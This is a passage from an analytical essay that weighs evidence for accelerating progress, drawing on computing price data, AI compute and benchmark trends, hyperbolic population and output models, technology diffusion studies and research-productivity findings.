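The rate for the first period is too small to distinguish from zero, and Nordhaus warns that the early data may contain large errors. Using another method, he found that computing improved by about 3 per cent a year before the war, roughly as fast as the economy as a whole.

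The modern figures are uncertain too, because no single test runs on every machine. Nordhaus linked several tests, starting with the time needed for an addition and ending with sets of demanding programs. When he compared two popular tests on the same 30 computers, performance per dollar rose by 24 per cent a year on one and 38 per cent on the other. Errors of that size would not hide the break in the 1940s, but they make small changes between later decades hard to interpret.

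The break coincided with the first electronic computers, which is good evidence that a new medium can raise the growth rate. But the rate then fell for three decades, more than tripled, and fell again.

Nordhaus also divides the history of computing hardware into seven stages, so growth in capacity can be compared with the arrival of stages. The first stage is manual calculation, and the others begin in about 1623 (mechanical), 1902 (electromechanical), 1939 (relays), 1942 (vacuum tubes), 1956 (transistors) and 1971 (microprocessors). The gaps between these dates are 279, 37, 3, 14 and 15 years, so they shrank until 1942 and then lengthened. Computers still run on microprocessors 55 years after that stage began.

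Computing power kept growing after microprocessors arrived, even though no new stage began. The typical machine of the 1950s, when transistors arrived, was about 70 times as fast as that of the 1940s. The typical machine of the 1970s, when microprocessors arrived, was about 630 times as fast as that of the 1950s. The typical machine of 2000–2006 still used microprocessors, but it was 11,000 times as fast as that of the 1970s. The price of computing also fell fastest during the microprocessor stage, in a decade that began fourteen years after the first microprocessor. Splitting this stage by adding multi-core processors or graphics chips would again make the dates depend on how finely the list divides recent history.

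### One break or continuous acceleration

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether progress in information technology had been exponential. They used six series on storage, data transmission and calculation, some measured by performance alone and others by performance per dollar. Five begin in the nineteenth century. They used only devices that set a new record, to avoid tracking every device.

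They fitted a curve whose growth rate can depend on the level already reached:

(1/*y*) × d*y*/d*t* = *βy*<sup>−*λ*</sup>

Here *y* is performance, *β* sets the overall speed, and *λ* determines the shape. If *λ* is 0, the curve is an exponential. If *λ* is negative, it is a hyperbola, and its doubling time shrinks by a fixed amount each year. With a *λ* of −0.1, for example, the doubling time gets about 25 days shorter every year.

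In all six series, *λ* was statistically significantly below zero, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the exponential model. This is some of the strongest support for acceleration in the debate, because the data are measurements of performance rather than dates of chosen events. The singularity dates were far too uncertain to be useful.

But they also tried a curve made of two exponentials, with one sudden change of growth rate. By a standard score that penalises extra constants, this curve did better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, though the differences were too small to decide between the two. Kurzweil's proposal, a double exponential whose growth rate grows exponentially, did worse than the hyperbola in four of the six.

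The two leading curves have different implications for Kurzweil's law. On a hyperbola, each advance makes the next one come sooner, as he claims. With a single break, technology improved at one steady rate, then switched to a faster steady rate. Nordhaus's table fits the single break better, since his growth rates after 1945 went down as well as up. Nagy and colleagues are wary of this interpretation. They argue that once a curve is allowed two parts, nothing rules out a third, and they do not treat their breaks as technological revolutions.

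Later hardware data give no sign that the acceleration continued. In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues found that the performance per dollar of chips used for machine learning doubled about every 2.1 years. Kurzweil gives a faster rate for the period since 2005, one doubling every sixteen months. Both rates are slower than Nordhaus's for 1985–2006. The comparison is rough because the machines and tests differ, and newer chips gain extra speed by calculating with less precise numbers.

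### Chips and training runs

The computing used to train AI systems has grown much faster than the performance of chips. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the computing used in notable training runs had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. In 2024 Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated that it had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, doubling every five to six months. Here too the growth rate rose once and then stayed about the same.

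Most of the growth after 2010 came from developers using more chips and running them for longer, which takes money. According to *Our latest work*, a list of publications from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, Anthropic's spending on computing rose about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's grew threefold a year. This source of growth has to slow, because if Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling every year, it would exceed the world's economic output within six years.

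The supply of AI hardware is also growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped AI processors with the computing power of about two million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations per second, so together the shipped processors could perform about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> per second, about 300 times the world's general-purpose computing capacity in 2007. The operations are not equivalent, because AI chips work with much less precise numbers.

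How fast capacity grows also depends on what one counts. Epoch AI found that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

### AI capabilities since 2019

Computing power is an input, and more of it does not necessarily produce a more capable system. Tests measure what AI systems can do, but Epoch AI notes that they tend to become too easy within one to three years, so no single test covers a long period.

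The Epoch Capabilities Index links many tests by assigning each model an ability and each test a difficulty, on the assumption that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as ability increases. Because different models take overlapping sets of tests, the index can compare two models that have no test in common. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and uses no information about release dates or computing power. Any acceleration in the index therefore comes from the test results, whereas Modis calculates complexity from dates.

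Growth in the index sped up once. Epoch AI found that the best models had improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. The early data are weak, and Epoch AI advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

Since then the pace has been steady. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the record-setting reasoning models and found a rise of 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. In the underlying data, the record rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is about 15 points a year in both halves of the period. If each advance made the next one come sooner, the second half should have been faster.

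However, the shape of the trend depends partly on the scale. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number". On a given test, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. This is a reasonable convention, but a point is not a natural unit like the byte. Stretching the upper end of the scale would turn the same straight line into an accelerating curve. A single number also hides differences in which tasks people and models do well. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on advanced science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

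METR's task lengths are easier to interpret because they are measured in hours of human work. Their growth also sped up. METR found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019–2025, but its January 2026 figures gave 89 days for the period since 2024, and later estimates were closer to four months. Epoch AI dates the change to October 2024 and estimates that the growth rate rose by 40 per cent. In 2026 the best models reached the limit of METR's tests. An early version of Claude Mythos could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. The series therefore cannot show whether the doubling time has shortened further.

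Both results could reflect a single step, a gradual acceleration or something in between. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method for detecting an acceleration looks for one break and that real changes may be more gradual. Newer results have not settled the question. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, but when Epoch AI gave them and four other models real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

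### Fast growth inside one stage

Even a clear acceleration in AI would be weak evidence for a law about epochs. Such a law describes the gaps between stages, and all the AI data since 2019 come from a single stage, electronic computing. If AI counts as a new epoch, it adds one date to the series, and that date doesn't depend on how quickly AI improved afterward. The arrival of reasoning models could count as another stage, but only on a list so detailed that it would also have to include hundreds of earlier methods.

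A few years of data can also give a misleading picture of the trend within a stage. In Nordhaus's figures, the annual fall in computer prices slowed from 42.5 to 22 per cent between 1955 and 1985, and an economist with only those figures might have concluded that computing was reaching its limits. Between 1975 and 1995 the rate more than tripled, which might have led someone who saw only this period to predict a singularity. Both trends reversed in the following decade, although both periods are longer than the whole record of AI progress since 2019.

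## Population and economic growth as a measure

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an equation in which world population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Economists have since fitted similar curves to world output. Neither measure depends on a list of milestones, and estimates of both go back at least ten thousand years, much further than records of computing.

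### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually expect a growing population to slow down. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply until they compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at protecting itself against nature. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, *N*:

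d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*<sup>1 + 1/*k*</sup>

They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and found a *k* of 0.99. The solution is:

*N* = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> / (2026.87 − *t*)<sup>0.99</sup>

The curve is almost a simple hyperbola because the exponent is so close to 1. The date 13 November is 0.87 of the way through the year, but naming an exact day was a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way.

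The table compares the formula with modern estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Modern estimates (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.17–0.3 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43–0.5 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.9–1.0 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 |

The date has passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people. The population is growing by a little over 0.8 per cent a year, and in 2024 the United Nations projected that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The formula also underestimates the population in the year 1, giving little more than half the lowest modern estimate.

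Population growth fell below the rate the formula required about twenty years before population itself fell below the curve. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts the peak growth rate at 2.1 per cent a year, in 1968, when the formula required only 1.7 per cent. By 1980 the formula required 2.1 per cent, while actual growth had slowed to about 1.8. But the fast growth of the 1960s had put population so far ahead that the curve did not catch up until the mid-1990s. In 1987 the systems scientist Umpleby published a letter in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the article and its predicted doomsday.

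The date was also less certain than its margin of error implied. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with a *k* of 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well. Korotayev likened the equation to his milestone curves, which become infinite at nearly the same date.

### What the date was for

Von Foerster and colleagues wanted governments to control population growth. They wrote that technology had always kept everyone fed and probably would continue to, so their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". To prevent this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady by reducing births to an average of just over two children per family.

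Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and used the equation to get attention. The subtitle of his paper was also conditional, giving the date only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". But in the text, he and his coauthors claimed they could predict doomsday to within about ten years. They expected the trend to last at least three more generations, but growth began to slow within one.

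Women had about five children on average in the early 1950s and have about 2.2 today. That is close to the target for the peoplo-stat. Most countries got there without a peoplo-stat, although China's one-child policy was an attempt at something similar.

### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the hyperbola. In his model, more people produce more ideas, and better ideas allow the land to support more people. The model relies on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea, such as a design of plough, whereas they cannot all farm the same field for themselves.

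In a simple version, output is *AP*<sup>*α*</sup>, where *A* is the level of technology and *P* is population. The amount of land is fixed and *α* is less than 1, so each additional worker adds less than the one before. Growth becomes hyperbolic in two steps:

1. Ideas support people. If income rises above subsistence, more children survive until it falls back, so output per person, *AP*<sup>*α*−1</sup>, stays constant. The growth rate of population is then the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − *α*.
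2. People produce ideas. If everyone is equally likely to invent something, technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, or *gP*, where *g* is a constant.

Putting the second step into the first gives:

(1/*P*) × d*P*/d*t* = *gP*/(1 − *α*)

The percentage growth rate is proportional to population, so growth is hyperbolic.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates for the past million years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) summarizes the result with an exponent, *B*. The growth rate is proportional to *P*<sup>*B*</sup>, where *P* is population. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential, and if *B* is 1, it is a simple hyperbola. Kremer's main estimate was 1.03. Roodman used another statistical method on data from 10,000 BCE onwards and found about half that. For any *B* above 0, the model predicts an infinite population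 at a finite date.

Kremer also had evidence from comparing regions, which did not depend on a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest. When Europeans made contact, the Old World did have the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. This fits the model well, but there are only four regions, and they also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

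The first step of the model no longer holds. As countries became richer, their people had fewer children rather than more, so better technology now raises incomes instead of population. Kremer allowed for this by letting population growth fall at high incomes. The change explains why population left the hyperbola, and it also means that the old acceleration gives little guidance about the future unless something else restores the link between output and the number of inventors. (The second step has problems too, because each new idea seems to take more researchers than before.)

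### Three growth modes

Accelerating growth can be described as a series of modes, each with its own constant doubling time, instead of as a smooth hyperbola. Hanson (1998) takes this approach in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitting three modes to estimates of world output over two million years. The figures below come from the paper's May 2000 revision.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Growth in output during the mode |
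|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | About 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE | About 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | Unfinished |

Hanson suggested that modes start small inside an older economy and become visible only when they are large enough to dominate it. He also suggested that the industrial mode may have been a new way of spreading knowledge, through networks of specialists instead of the slow movement of seeds and tools. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double, but he called the evidence for this idea weak.

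To predict the next mode, he assumed it would speed up growth as much as earlier modes had. Farming doubled output about 246 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. He got a third estimate, 2.1 weeks, by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode with a doubling time of 34 million years. If output doubled every two weeks, it would grow about 67 million-fold in a year.

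If further modes followed the same pattern, one that doubled output every two weeks would increase it several hundred-fold in about four months, and the next would need less than a day. The series would therefore end at a finite date, as hyperbolic growth does, even though growth within each mode is exponential.

Hanson's method for dating the next mode worked badly. He assumed that the industrial mode would end once output had grown by as much as it had under foraging or farming, which gave 1976 or 1996. Both dates had already passed when he published the revision. A four-mode version of the model gave 1963, 2032 or 2066. In a later revision, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days.

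Three modes provide only two transitions for estimating the next, and the evidence for the first mode, foraging, is poor. It relies on an estimate of half a million people about 750,000 years ago. Roodman found that the area and population density behind this estimate multiply to 9.65 million, more than twice the number usually assumed for 10,000 BCE. With that figure, population would have fallen during the foraging mode instead of growing steadily.

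The modes fitted the data much better than a hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7 per cent compared with 10 per cent. But they use eight adjustable constants, while a hyperbola has two or three, so they should fit more closely. Later growth is a better test. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of more than 11 per cent a year, and the model implies about 5.5 per cent in 2020, halfway through the transition. In the years before the pandemic, the world economy grew by only 3 to 4 per cent a year.

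### Infinite output in 2047

Earlier curves left no room for chance events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman included them with a type of mathematics that financial economists use for share prices. In outline, his equation is:

growth rate = *sY*<sup>*B*</sup> + *δ* + random shock

Here *Y* is world output, *s* sets how strongly reinvested output raises growth, and *δ* is mainly the loss of old equipment and knowledge. A shock changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth, so an early plague can delay all later growth. In one of twenty simulated histories Roodman plotted, output became infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it was still finite in 5000 CE.

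His preferred data run from 10,000 BCE, when he assumes four million people lived on $400 a year each, to 2019, when output was $73.6 trillion (both in 1990 dollars). These data give a *B* of 0.55, which means an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories.

Starting from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but it remained practically certain. This probability assumes that the equation is and will remain correct, as did the narrow margin on the doomsday date predicted in 1960. The same equation fitted to population alone gives a median date of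 2175. When it is fitted to output per person, that quantity becomes infinite by 6600 BCE in a typical simulated history.

Roodman also tested the equation by fitting it only to the data before a given year and predicting output in that year. If the equation were correct, actual output would be spread evenly across the predicted range. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near the top of the range, and output since 1990 has been near the bottom. The equation therefore predicted neither the strength of the Industrial Revolution nor the recent slowdown.

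Growth since 2019 has widened the gap. On a smooth curve with a *B* of 0.55 that becomes infinite in 2047, the annual growth rate is about 1.8 (1/0.55) divided by the number of years left, which is 6.5 per cent in 2019 and nearly 9 per cent in 2026. On this curve, output would have risen by about half between 2019 and 2025, but it rose by less than a fifth. The pandemic explains only part of the difference.

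Roodman does not expect infinite output, because new ideas take time to spread and energy and natural resources are limited. When he added depletable resources to a related model, output soared and then collapsed. He takes the infinity in his model as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow explosively or shrink.

He also points out that economic theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. Suppose an economy produces one unit of output from one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology. If it doubles the first three, output doubles, and if it doubles technology as well, output quadruples. With four times as much to reinvest, it can add four units of each input instead of one. Each input then triples from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36. Economists avoid this acceleration in standard models by assuming that technology and the workforce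 grow at fixed rates set outside the model. That assumption has become more realistic for the workforce, since richer countries no longer turn extra output into more people.

### How reliable the early figures are

The historical evidence for acceleration may be weaker than these models suggest. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seemed to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that growth had certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this was part of a much older trend. A single jump in growth explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration does.

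The figures for output are even less independent. No one recorded world output in ancient times, so Roodman assumed subsistence income in 10,000 BCE and let income rise and fall with population between the few dates with estimates. Historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the land, but world income per person falls between 1300 and 1400 in his series.

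An error in one population estimate can remove the early acceleration. The standard estimates are 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. The table shows the effect if the true figure for the year 1 was 50 per cent higher.

| Population in the year 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Doubling time, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
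| 255 million | 1,670 years | 2,030 years |

If 170 million people were alive in the year 1, population growth later sped up, but if 255 million were, it slowed down. Both numbers are within the range of published estimates.

Roodman tested the effect of errors by raising or lowering all the early figures together, by up to a factor of 2.7 for the oldest. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050, so an error shared by all the early figures hardly matters. The test does not resolve Garfinkel's objection, because it moved every figure in the same direction, and errors in opposite directions at neighbouring dates can create or hide an acceleration.

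The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote the longest reply in the discussion below Garfinkel's essay. He accepted that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are too poor to show acceleration, but thought this removed only one of several pieces of evidence. Growth since 1500, where the data are better, has accelerated over several centuries, and he argued that three separate exponentials fit this period very badly. He also thought that a model with more constants should start with a lower probability. In his view, people believe in separate jumps mainly because history books divide the past into an agricultural and an industrial revolution. He argued that anyone who rejects guesses about ancient populations should be equally wary of that division.

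Another participant found jumps more plausible because they have specific explanations, such as the start of farming. Christiano agreed that its start might have caused a real jump, since farming could keep growing when the supply of wild food could not. He thought the Industrial Revolution had too many rival explanations to single out one sudden cause.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* is exactly 1, even though any value above 0 would produce a singularity. But Roodman found separate jumps quite plausible and thought they might all be in the past. In *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who has used accelerating growth in arguments about AI, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

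Christiano's argument about the period since 1500 is strong, but it does not distinguish hyperbolic growth from a single slow transition to modern growth, because growth accelerates over those centuries in both cases. The two cases differ at earlier and later times. The early data are too poor to tell them apart, so the years since the transition are more informative.

### The slowdown since 1973

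The next table shows average annual growth. The figures up to 1998 are estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, and the last row is a rough calculation from United Nations and International Monetary Fund data.

| Period | Population | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| 1950–1973 | 1.9% | 4.9% |
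| 1973–1998 | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| 2000–2025 | 1.1% | 3.5% |

The growth rate of world output rose until 1973, apart from a pause during the world wars and the Depression. It then fell and has not returned to its earlier level, although rapid growth in China and India raised it somewhat after 2000. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund estimated growth of 3.3 per cent for 2025 and expected about the same for 2026. At that rate, output doubles in a little over 20 years, compared with about 14 years at the 1950–1973 rate.

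According to a comment in *Hyperbolic growth*, the world economy was growing by about 6 per cent a year in 1965. It has doubled three times since then, and growth is now little more than half as fast. With a *B* of 0.55, three doublings should have made growth about three times as fast. The comment describes such a long slowdown as apparently unprecedented and suggests that the fastest growth may be in the past. The figures for ancient times are too poor to show whether the slowdown is unprecedented, but one lasting three doublings is hard to dismiss as a brief interruption.

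Output growth has fallen by 1.4 percentage points since 1950–1973, and slower population growth accounts for 0.8 points of that, more than half. Output per person is still growing by more than 2 per cent a year, so the slowdown does not mean that technical progress has stopped. Roodman considers AI the most plausible way for growth to accelerate again. In Kremer's model, machines that invent things would speed up growth as larger populations once did, because a richer world could build more of them. World growth up to 2025 shows no sign of such an effect.

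## Whether progress speeds up further progress

A trend is more credible if a known cause would produce it. Kurzweil's proposed cause is feedback, in which each stage of evolution or technology speeds up the next. The argument has three premises:

1. Each stage supplies tools for building the next.
2. Better tools help more than the growing difficulty of further advances hinders.
3. The same process has operated since the origin of life.

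### Tools for the next stage

In many cases, one stage supplies tools for another. Engineers use computers to design chips, and nobody could have invented writing without language. But one stage can be necessary for the next without making it come sooner. Nervous systems could not have evolved without cells, yet they appeared roughly three billion years after cells did. Dependence of this kind explains the order of the stages, but it explains shrinking gaps only if the tools also speed up progress enough.

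### When the gains outweigh the difficulty

Economists have a simple model for how large that amount must be. Let *A* be the level of technology, and suppose that a fixed number of researchers improve it at the rate:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*φ*</sup>

Here *k* is a constant, and *φ* measures how much past progress helps or hinders new progress. The percentage growth rate is (d*A*/d*t*)/*A*, or *kA*<sup>*φ*−1</sup>, so as *A* grows, the rate falls if *φ* is below 1, stays constant if *φ* is 1, and rises if *φ* is above 1.

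Suppose that doubling the level of technology lets the same researchers add 50 per cent more each year. Past progress helps them, but technology's percentage growth rate falls by a quarter, because they are adding 1.5 times as much to something twice as large. The percentage growth rate rises only if they can add more than twice as much, which is a much stronger condition than past progress helping them at all.

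Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the condition as the gain in research productivity from better AI divided by the loss from harder problems. This ratio is similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. When it is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and when it is below 1, the effect fades.

In this model, more money and more researchers can make progress very fast even when the ratio is below 1. The ratio can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. The time needed to develop each new generation also limits how fast progress can go. With a ratio of 1.5 and a development time of six months, the effect of an improvement takes at least ten months to double, however much research the developers do. The acceleration ends if the remaining problems become hard enough to push the ratio below 1 again.

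### What genes, culture and engineering share

Natural selection, culture and engineering all keep what works and build on it. They also combine existing parts into new things, the assumption from which Bellina and colleagues derived their accelerating curve. But a growing number of possible combinations speeds up progress only if enough of them are tried.

Evolution does not seem to have become better at testing mutations on the line that led to humans. Some bacteria divide every half hour, and the Earth has around 10<sup>30</sup> of them. Large animals take years to reproduce and have populations many orders of magnitude smaller, so natural selection tests far fewer of their mutations per century. Larger populations produce more mutations and, in Kremer's model, more ideas, but population size therefore cannot be the shared cause of acceleration in evolution and human history.

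Sex and more flexible control of genes may have made up for part of this loss, because they let evolution use existing genes in new combinations. Nobody has shown that such changes kept shortening the wait for the next stage.

Culture is faster for a different reason. People can learn from others besides their parents, and they can pass on an improvement within days instead of generations. They can also look for a solution deliberately, which natural selection cannot do. The move from genes to culture could therefore have greatly raised the pace of change, but a switch to a faster mechanism is not evidence that one mechanism had been speeding up for four billion years.

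### How quickly inventions spread

The evidence is better for the period since about 1800. If progress speeds up further progress, useful inventions should reach other inventors sooner than they once did. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, and that newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

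Many countries have no record of when a technology first arrived, so the study inferred the date from later statistics. In its model, the use of a technology grows steeply at first and then more slowly, so a curve that is already flattening indicates an early arrival. In the working-paper version, Comin and Hobijn (2008) obtained plausible and precise dates for 836 of 1,278 country-technology pairs. Countries took 4.3 fewer years to adopt a technology for every ten years later it was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it did not begin with computers. It cannot continue forever, because at that rate an adoption lag of 100 years would reach zero for inventions made about 230 years later.

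*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) used a similar method for 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The table shows some of the results.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 28 |
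| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Some of these differences come from the choice of starting date. The lag for solar power starts with a laboratory cell, while the lag for 4G starts with a commercial launch. The lag for electric cars starts with a General Motors prototype, although electric cars were on the road in the 1890s. The figures for 4G also count everyone within reach of a network, including people who do not use it.

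The newest technologies are too recent to have long adoption lags. The data on 4G end in 2023, so no measured lag can be longer than 14 years, and the average leaves out countries that adopt it later. This cutoff does not explain the older part of the trend. Cars had more than a century to spread, but nine-tenths of the countries with usable estimates had adopted them within 66 years.

A technology can reach a country early without being widely used there. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that rich and poor countries had become more alike in when they adopted technologies but less alike in how widely they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones, though the gap has closed for mobile networks.

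Shorter lags are still some of the best evidence for feedback, because ships, telegraphs and the internet helped later inventions to spread.

### The race to 100 million users

A popular comparison makes the acceleration look far more dramatic. According to the blog post *The Speed of Now* (2026), the telephone took 75 years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. But the United States had fewer than 50 million people when Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, so a fixed number of users is a much harder target for old inventions than for new ones.

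The telephone and ChatGPT are also timed from different stages of development. The telephone needed wires, exchanges and a device in each home. ChatGPT began as a free website in 2022, when billions of people already had a suitable device and an internet connection. Counting from the first experimental language models would make its adoption look much slower.

The figure for ChatGPT is also an estimate. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* traces it to Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, and concludes that the game Pokémon GO grew faster than ChatGPT.

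An earlier version of the comparison used the number of years to reach 50 million users and showed the internet far ahead of radio and television. In *The Internet as Hyperbole*, Gisle Hannemyr (2003) found that the early adoption rates of all three were of the same order of magnitude, especially when measured as a share of the population. A 2004 article in *Communications of the ACM* cited him for the opposite conclusion. On his website, Hannemyr wonders whether the people who cited him had read past his abstract, which opens with the widespread belief he set out to test.

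### Patents and lists of innovations

Counts of inventions are more direct evidence than adoption lags of whether new things appear more often. In 2021 the economist Bryan Kelly and colleagues compared the texts of about nine million American patents, going back to 1840. They rated a patent as important if it differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones, since that resemblance suggests that other inventors built on it. They called the highest-rated tenth "breakthroughs".

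Breakthrough patents came in three waves, in the second half of the nineteenth century, in the 1920s and 1930s, and after about 1980. The waves were roughly half a century apart, so they neither came faster nor died out. But the method could have hidden a gradual acceleration. Kelly and colleagues adjusted each patent's score for the average of its year because language changes over time, and this adjustment would also remove a steady rise in the importance of all patents.

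In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner reached the more pessimistic conclusion that innovation per person had peaked in 1873 and then fallen. He took more than 7,000 innovations from a history of science and technology and divided the number per year by the world's population. By 2005 the rate was about seven innovations a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. American patents per person had peaked in 1915.

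Kurzweil objected that the list was arbitrary and therefore could not measure innovation. Critics have said much the same about his own milestones. The futurist John Smart argued that many modern advances happen inside existing machines and software, where historians are unlikely to count them separately. Historians may also take decades to recognize an important invention. That would lower the count for recent years, whereas the usual bias in milestone lists raises it.

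Dividing by population also hides growth in the total number of innovations. The world had about twelve times as many people in 2005 as in 1600, so the same rate per person means about twelve times as many innovations per year. Much of that growth in population was in poor countries, where few people had the education or money to become inventors. Huebner's figures are therefore weak evidence that innovation was declining, but they do not support the idea that each generation of inventors achieves more than the last.

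### More research for the same growth

In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared measured improvements with the research effort behind them, rather than relying on lists. They converted research spending into a number of researchers by dividing it by the wage of highly skilled workers, then calculated the percentage growth per researcher.

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Each doubling needed about 14 per cent more research than the one before. Research productivity declined similarly for crop yields and medicines. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while productivity growth had not increased.

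The effort needed rose 18-fold even though chip designers in 2014 had far better computers than those of 1971, so in that industry the growing difficulty outweighed the gain from better tools. Moore's law continued because companies kept hiring more researchers and spending more money. Better chips brought in the money for more research, which is also a kind of feedback, but it kept growth steady rather than speeding it up.

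### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) uses these results to argue that accelerating growth in machine intelligence is poorly supported. The hypothesis is that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He does not claim this is impossible, but he thinks such an unusual prediction needs strong evidence.

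Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research.

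Bottlenecks could also slow the process. If nine-tenths of a program's running time is eliminated but the rest cannot be reduced, the program becomes only ten times as fast. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build, and chips eventually reach physical limits.

Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent as they were then.

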